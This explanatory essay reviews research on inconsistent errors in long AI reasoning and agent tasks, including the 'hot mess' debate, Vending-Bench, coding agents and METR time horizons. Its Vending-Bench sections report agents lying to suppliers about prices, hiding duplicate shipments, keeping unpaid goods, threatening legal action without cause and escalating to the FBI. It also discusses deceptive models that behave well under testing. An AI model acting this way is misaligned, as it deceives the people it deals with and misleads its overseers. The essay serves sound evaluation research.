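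Small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, were also trained to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks made smaller errors, but variance made up a larger share of that error. The networks used greedy decoding, so this variance is between runs from different starting points and doesn't show that repeated attempts at the same problem would differ.

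Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Natural variation between short and long attempts had a much larger effect.

Averaging several attempts reduced inconsistency more reliably. With o4-mini on GPQA, the researchers averaged the probabilities from up to 32 attempts. Variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, and bias stayed the same. If bias² is 0.4 and variance is 0.6, averaging four attempts cuts the variance to 0.15 and error-incoherence from 60% to 27%. No number of attempts would bring the total error below 0.4. The method also works only if the model can restart the task from the same point, which is often impossible once it has acted in the outside world.

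### Cause or symptom

The split at the median rules out question difficulty as the explanation, but attempts at the same question differ in more than length. An attempt that starts badly may run long and reach almost any answer, in which case the bad start causes both the length and the inconsistency. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong post, suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one. This would be a property of the question and would tell us little about the model. Long reasoning would still be less consistent, but the remedy might be better questions instead of shorter traces.

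Deliberately changing the length of the reasoning is a better test, but the result depends on the method. A larger reasoning budget made most models slightly more consistent, but Ghosal and colleagues (2025), whom Hägele and colleagues cite, found that answers varied more when they lengthened traces by inserting "Wait". Feng and colleagues (2025), also cited there, improved accuracy by removing failed branches from the reasoning. Length alone therefore seems unlikely to be the cause. The content of the added text probably matters more, since a useful check can correct an error, while an abandoned attempt can bias later reasoning towards its mistakes.

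The evidence in *AbductionBench*, the test of finding explanations, is weaker on this point. Accuracy was highest for short chains of reasoning and declined as they grew. For two of the three models plotted, it fell below the model's accuracy when answering directly. The paper reports only an association between longer traces and lower accuracy. It compares traces within datasets, but the longer ones may still come from harder questions. If the direct-answer accuracy is an average over all questions, the model might have done just as badly on those harder ones without reasoning.

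Wrong traces can also be shorter than right ones. Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, gave five models logical formulas and asked whether any choice of true and false values would satisfy them. For example, making B true satisfies "(A or B) and (not A or B)". They compared wrong and right traces on the same formula with the same prompt. The table gives the average length of each in characters.

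| Wrong traces from | Right traces from | Length when wrong | Length when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 3,294 | 7,936 |
| OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B | 2,059 | 7,901 |
| Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B | 3,555 | 2,284 |
| Llama3-8B | Llama3-8B | 3,449 | 3,208 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 2,754 | 2,692 |
| OLMo2-13B | OLMo2-13B | 2,107 | 2,319 |

In the first comparison, which covers 105 pairs, the wrong traces were less than half as long as the right ones, but Qwen3-14B generally writes more than the other models. In the comparison between two Llama models, the wrong traces were longer. In the three comparisons within a single model, they were sometimes slightly longer and sometimes slightly shorter, but they always contained more backtracking. In Llama3-8B, for example, 3.9% of sentences in wrong traces abandoned an earlier assumption, compared with 2.1% in right ones.

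The study provides little evidence about very long traces. Most of its traces run to about a thousand tokens, and Sourav and Balwani excluded looping and truncated traces from the comparison. That makes sense for studying completed reasoning, but it removes the failures that most obviously involve length.

Llama3-70B made a consistent error on formulas that can't be satisfied, claiming in 80% of its completed answers that they were satisfiable. It kept testing possible assignments, when it needed to show that every assignment led to a contradiction. When the researchers reran 52 of these failures and asked the model only to try again carefully, it corrected 6. When they told it to split the problem into cases and look for contradictions, it corrected 44. The second prompt also said that the formula might be unsatisfiable, which was true of all 52, so part of the improvement may come from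 that hint.

### Accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues compare bias to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues a goal its developers did not intend, because a system with a wrong goal should produce the same unwanted outcome repeatedly. They compare variance to an industrial accident. Since errors became less consistent as models reasoned and acted for longer, they infer that future failures on long tasks will more often resemble accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but causes a meltdown because it gets distracted by French poetry.

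They make an exception for cases where training rewards the wrong goal. A more capable model should pursue that goal more consistently, and this bias could come to dominate its errors. They therefore want more research on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training scores it.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, another LessWrong post, RobertM (2026) objects that the inference depends on using "incoherence" in two senses. In everyday English, an incoherent agent can't pursue a goal effectively. The technical measure is only the share of error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely "incoherent" by this measure but hardly ever wrong, and RobertM sees no reason why it couldn't pursue a harmful goal.

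Two of the paper's authors replied beneath the post. One agreed that the word had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superintelligence. This author preferred "cross-sample error-consistency" and noted that they had not studied whether errors within a single transcript are related. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The other author defended the inference, arguing that if nearly all of a model's error is variance, any goal it wrongly pursues is unlikely to stay the same between copies of the model or over time.

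This reply holds only if errors on the tests reveal something about goals. RobertM points out that a consistent error can come from a lack of ability as well as from pursuing the wrong goal. Llama3-70B's false claims about logical formulas, for example, are very consistent but come from using the wrong procedure. The second author answered that a lack of ability can itself produce a consistent tendency. That is true, but it means the measure can't distinguish a lack of ability from a wrong goal. The safety questions relate more closely to goals, but they record only what a model says it would do.

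RobertM also argues that the paper leaves out deceptive models, which would behave well during testing and pursue their own goals later. The second author replied that the framework covers such a model, because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted, which is bias. That is correct by definition, but the researchers can only measure bias in the behaviour they observe, and a model that hid its goal during the tests would show little of it.

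The disagreement about model size is largely about emphasis, and both sides' readings fit the data. RobertM notes that in most of the experiments, errors stayed about as consistent or became more consistent as models grew. The second author holds that greater size does not reliably make errors more consistent, and the revised blog post calls the relationship inconsistent.

Commenters raised two further objections. One called the result trivial because everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks. But hard questions could just as well produce more consistent mistakes, as trick questions do, and difficulty can't explain the difference between short and long attempts at the same question. The other commenter pointed out that varying one's actions is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect rock, paper, scissors player chooses at random, which could be scored as incoherence. This is a problem when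 applying the measure to open-ended behaviour, but not to multiple-choice questions with one right answer.

The commenter David Johnston gave a better argument for the inference than the paper does. A highly capable system with a wrong goal would usually know the best way to achieve it and do that each time, so its failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a system is not of this kind. He nevertheless described the paper's results as "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI. That seems fair, given that the experiments used exam questions, software repairs and models from 2025.

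A third LessWrong post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding about length but objects that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. Repeated attempts can disagree because the model sometimes ends in a loop, loses an intermediate result, or abandons a correct answer. Each of these would raise error-incoherence, so a developer would have to read the traces to find out which had happened.

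## Agents that work for hours or months of simulated time

A coding agent leaves a clearer record of its mistakes than a single reasoning trace does, because each edit changes a file. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this record to study failed repairs to real software. They wrote a program that compares what an agent did with a known correct fix, and applied it to 16,758 runs by seven models.

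The five stronger models usually found the right place in the code. On SWE-bench Verified, with two of the three agent programs tested, 60% to 69% of their failed runs edited the correct functions and still produced a wrong repair. (On a second set of problems, which covers four programming languages, they more often failed to find the right code at all.)

The researchers classified 914 failures in which one agent program, SWE-Agent, had found the right place in the code. In the largest group, which they call "coherence collapse", the agent reaches the correct code, but its final patch abandons or breaks its earlier progress. This group has two parts.

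| Type of failure | Share of all 914 | Shortest quarter of runs | Longest quarter of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more edits to the right file, none of which lasts | 29.1% | 10.5% | 52.9% |
| A nearly correct patch, later spoiled | 10.6% | 10–11% | 10–11% |
| Coherence collapse in total | 39.7% | 21.7% | 63.7% |

The total rises steeply with length, but only because of the repeated edits. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these agents may run long because they keep changing their edits, rather than the reverse. An agent in a short run also has less opportunity to make three edits. The program's test is looser than the definition, since it looks for three edits that have little in common with the known fix, so an agent that never had a good repair can count as a case of collapse.

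The spoiled patches are better evidence that agents lose progress they had made. To count as good, an edit had to contain more than half of the lines that the known fix removes and more than half of the tokens that it adds. Of the 97 patches, 5 were identical to the known fix and passed the full set of tests, 25 were nearly identical, and most of the rest matched it in part. The spoiling edit typically came about six steps after the good one. The rate of spoiling was the same at every length, so a filling context window is unlikely to be the main cause.

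One of the five cases is a run by Qwen3-32B on Django, a framework for building websites. The bug was that Django's text field set up a maximum-length check even when nobody had specified a maximum. At step 34, the agent added the missing condition, exactly as in the known fix. At step 48, it made the same repair again, but replaced a larger block of code and deleted a neighbouring line that text fields need. The patch it finally submitted contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

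This resembles the reasoning traces in which a model finds a correct answer and then drops it, except that the agent could have run a test at step 34 and stopped.

In a GPT-5 run on another Django bug, the agent tried four times to edit the right file. The last two attempts failed because it tried to replace text that its own earlier edits had already changed. It then gave up on that file and changed an unrelated one.

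### Running a vending machine

Most agent tests use tasks that are both long and hard. Backlund and Petersson (2025) designed *Vending-Bench* to be long but made of easy steps, like the running sum. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day for the machine's location. It finds wholesalers through a search engine, orders by email, sets prices, and instructs a second agent that can fill the machine and collect the cash.

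GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using facts about real companies. A formula determines each day's sales from the price, the weather, the day of the week, the season and the variety of products. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

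A run consumes about 25 million tokens, most of them text that the agent rereads with each new message. The agent sees at most the last 30,000 tokens of its history at a time, so it has to save anything it needs for longer in one of three kinds of notes.

The table gives results for some of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, with five runs each. The human played once, for five hours, and was still selling when the time ran out on day 67.

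| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 344 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 |

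Results varied widely between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than twice as much as the human on average, yet in its worst run it sold nothing. In its best run, it tracked the daily sales of each product and worked out that weekends were busier, which the human never noticed. But even in that run, it kept ordering new goods when it could have refilled the machine from storage, and much of its wealth was unsold stock.

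### From a late delivery to the FBI

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run covered about 18 simulated days. The run began to go wrong when the agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived and told a second agent to stock the machine with the missing goods. The resulting error messages were correct. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agent searched for emergency contacts and wrote to an executive team that didn't exist.

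It had also misread the rules, writing as if ten days without sales would end the business, when the real condition was ten days without paying the fee. Around message 245 it announced that it was closing down. The simulation has no way to close the business, so it kept charging the $2 fee, which the agent reported to the FBI as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When it received the automatic reminder to continue its mission, it replied that the business was dead and no mission existed. Later it declared the business impossible under the laws of physics. The run went on to message 1,076, but the agent made no further attempt to sell anything, although by its own count it still had $476.

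The other failures usually started when an agent read the expected delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed on that morning that the goods were already there, though they might arrive later in the day. What followed depended on the model. In its worst run, o3-mini typed out the names of its tools as ordinary text instead of calling them, for about 1,300 messages. Each message added another example for the model to copy, which looks like self-conditioning, though Backlund and Petersson didn't test for it. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened legal action against a supplier that had in fact sent the goods, and shortened the supplier's deadline from 30 days to one second.

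Agents rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did after writing at message 245 that its business had failed. Hundreds of messages later, it began to describe itself in the style of a short story, in which the agent checked its inbox. It noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine, so it stocked the machine and made some sales.

### Full context windows

To test whether the agents failed because their histories had become too long, Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's 30,000-token memory filled up with the day its sales stopped. Across nine models, the correlation was only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory was full after 51 days on average, but it kept selling until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, before its memory filled on day 32.

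The correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and would fill its memory only on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that a full memory causes failure, because a model that sends many messages per simulated day will both fill its memory and stop selling on an earlier date.

The memory held far fewer tokens than these models could read, which was between 100,000 and 2 million. GPT-4o mini did worse when given more history, in tests with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The breakdowns therefore don't seem to come from running out of room, nor mainly from forgetting old messages. They usually began with a wrong belief about the current state, such as whether an order had arrived, and the text that followed from that belief then filled the history.

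### Newer agents in the same business

Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since replaced it with *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version that lasts a full simulated year. Suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. Agents also get better tools for notes and reminders. Only the final bank balance counts, so hoarding stock no longer helps. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

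GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and show no sign of getting worse. In the original test, every model had become much less active after about 120 days. The strongest agents therefore no longer typically collapse as models did in early 2025, though we can't tell from an average over five runs how bad the worst run was.

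Newer models aren't always better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The older Opus 5 averaged $11,182.

Claude Fable 5.2 reportedly came 12th because it recognised the test and misjudged what was happening in it. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' account that the model remembered details from the paper about the test, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that its trading partners weren't real. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Some of its suspicions were right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers. This was a consistent misjudgement over a whole year, unlike the breakdown that ended with the FBI, but a leaderboard would show both only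 as low scores. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark with vending machines at several sites, also makes the point that final results reveal little about why an agent failed.

A high score can also hide problems. Andon Labs found that all three models it tested in September 2026 lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. By this standard, these agents hadn't lost track of the facts.

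Andon Labs also lets models start real businesses in *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Its entries include Santa Picked Up, which made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two sales and lost $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so these figures are not evidence of incoherence.

### Long data analyses

An agent analysing data may need an earlier version of its work, whereas one running a shop mostly needs to know how things stand today. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has 68 tasks built from public analyses on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and each task is a series of about 33 requests. At the 24th request of a task about Netflix, the agent has to take the markets selected in the previous step but score them as they stood at step 12, before a later penalty was applied.

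The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48.45% of requests correctly. Accuracy dropped by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of the tasks. Long-horizon errors made up 52% to 69% of failures, depending on the model. Most were earlier mistakes carried forward or failures to track which version of the analysis applied.

Mistakes carry forward, so the drop doesn't mean that the models reasoned that much worse late in the task. Later requests can also depend on more earlier results, and requests to restore an old version were the hardest kind.

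The agents worked in a notebook that kept all their variables and results, but they had to choose the right version to use. Taking more steps did not reliably improve scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about two and a half times as many steps as GPT-5.4 and scored slightly lower, at 41.6% against 43.5%.

*UltraHorizon* (2025) tests agents on less structured work, in which they explore three simulated environments to discover hidden rules. Human participants scored higher than the agents, which used models that are now old, and simply scaling up the agents' effort did not close the gap.

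### What an agent has that a single trace lacks

An agent can use information from its environment to correct itself. If it forgets how much stock it has, it can check, and a failed test can show that a repair doesn't work. So an error doesn't have to persist the way a wrong subtotal does in a long calculation.

Outside information helps only if the agent asks for it and interprets it correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet misread a correct error message about the missing goods as a sign of a system failure. The Qwen3-32B agent could have tested its repair to the text field before making it a second time.

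An agent can also store its state in notes and files instead of keeping it all in context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never looked one up. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may still have helped it reason. Memory size did not significantly affect how often GPT-4o mini used its notes, although an agent with less memory should need them more. Notes can also preserve bad decisions. For example, Grok 4.7 recorded a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers.

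Finally, an operator can stop an agent and restart it from a saved state with a clean history. MAKER, the system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, does something similar at every step. Restarting works well for code, where old files are easy to restore, but it is harder for a business because the agent can't take back emails it has already sent to suppliers.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives models and skilled people the same tasks and times the people. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It does not measure how long the model itself can run. In the original Vending-Bench, a run took 5 to 10 real hours, and the human participant needed 5 hours for 67 simulated days. At that pace, a simulated year would take a person about 27 hours.

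In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. The 50% figure is a lower bound because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used at the time.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in 2025 that connects the two horizons. It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent still on course has the same chance of failing in each further minute of the task. It is the horizon formula for steps, applied to time. If λ is the hazard, the chance of completing a task of length t is

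P(t) = e^(−λt)

Setting P to one half gives λ = ln 2 / T₅₀, where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is then

T₈₀ = T₅₀ · ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 · T₅₀

For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the model gives these values:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes |

The measured 80% horizon is about two hours shorter than the predicted one. Under the model, Mythos Preview should fail 13% of tasks that take a person 3 hours 6 minutes, but it fails 20% of them. The gap may be even larger, because the 50% horizon used in the prediction is a lower bound. If the true value were 24 hours, the predicted 80% horizon would be 7.7 hours.

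One possible reason is that some failures have little to do with length, such as when an agent misunderstands the request at the start. If 10% of runs fail for such reasons and the rest have a constant hazard with a half-life of 19 hours, the two horizons are close to METR's figures.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would have the same effect. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but half of the tasks have a half-life of 4.5 hours and the other half have a half-life of 130 hours. Overall success is then about 80% at 3 hours 6 minutes and 50% at 16 hours, because the first group fails early while the second rarely fails at these lengths.

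If agents made errors at a rising rate as they worked, their 50% and 80% horizons would be closer together than under a constant error rate, because success would stay high on short tasks and then fall quickly. Mythos Preview's horizons are further apart instead. In the formula that *The Deterministic Horizon* fitted to GPT-4o's swapping puzzles, where errors become more likely with every step, the 80% horizon is about 41% of the 50% horizon. It is 32% under a constant error rate and at most 19% for Mythos Preview. METR's figures therefore provide no evidence that Mythos Preview's errors become more frequent over a long task, but they don't rule it out, since a varied mixture of tasks could hide the effect.

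Part of the gap may also come from the measurement. METR's usual method assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, and was close to METR's straight line elsewhere. The lack of change between 2 and 30 minutes also conflicts with a constant hazard, under which a model with a half-life of 15 minutes should complete 91% of two-minute tasks but only 25% of half-hour ones. Human working time seems to be a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to fail, at least for short tasks.

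The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that changed all human times by the same factor would shift both horizons together, so it can't explain the gap between them.

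METR's November 2026 update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the new version includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

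Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google about their internal use of AI, and says that OpenAI's 80% horizon on such work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He suspects that tests favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to score them. Such tasks are also easier for agents, which can often check their own work on them. Real work also differs from benchmarks in ways such as unclear requests and missing background, so slower growth there needn't mean that agents lose coherence.

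### Delegating long tasks

Under the constant-hazard model, dividing a long task into separately checked parts reduces the work needed to complete it. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and the task would take a person 40 hours. If someone checks only the final result and has the agent start again whenever it is wrong, each attempt succeeds 18% of the time, so the agent does about 226 hours' worth of work on average to get one good result. If someone checks after every five hours' worth and the agent redoes only the faulty part, the average falls to about 50 hours. Checking every hour reduces it only to about 42, so very frequent checks add little.

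This calculation assumes that checks use no resources and find every error, and that the task divides into parts that someone can judge separately. Dividing it this way is often the main difficulty. If the calculation used METR's measured 80% horizon instead, one in five parts would fail when each part was only about three hours long.

Checkpoints preserve good results that an agent might later spoil. If the system in Kim and colleagues' study had saved each version of the code that passed the tests, it would have rescued all five repairs that matched the known fix. They estimate that checkpoints could have rescued at most 30 of the 97 spoiled patches. Testing after every relevant edit could multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40, so they recommend deciding when to test by using a signal that takes less computation. In ordinary work, a bug often survives because no existing test detects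 it, so someone has to write a suitable test before the system can identify a repaired version to save.

An outside check should draw on something other than the agent's account of its actions. A program that compares the agent's orders with the actual inventory could have prevented the most common breakdown in Vending-Bench. Where no such record exists, other models can provide a weaker check. Kim and colleagues reran GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified and confirmed that a file was relevant whenever at least three of six other models had also opened it. The success rate rose from 66% to 69%, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). About half of the confirmed files were not part of the known fix, and GPT-5 newly solved 39 problems but failed 24 that it had solved before.

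Limits on spending have to cover both the money an agent controls and the cost of running it. A year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. A fixed total alone lets a stuck agent use up the whole budget. When o3-mini stopped calling its tools correctly, a rule that ended the run after, say, 50 messages without a successful action would have saved more than 1,200 messages. But an agent busy with the wrong task, such as writing to the FBI, would not trigger this rule, so the limit should also depend on progress towards the goal.

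Human review is most valuable just before an action that no one can undo, such as a payment, a contract or an email to a customer. Nobody can read everything an agent writes, because Andon Labs puts the output of one simulated year at 60 to 100 million tokens, and 60 million tokens is roughly 45 million words. Reviewers have to rely on samples and alarms, and they need to check how the agent behaved as well as its final result. Someone who checked only the bank balance would have rated GPT-6 Sol an excellent manager and missed that it lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.
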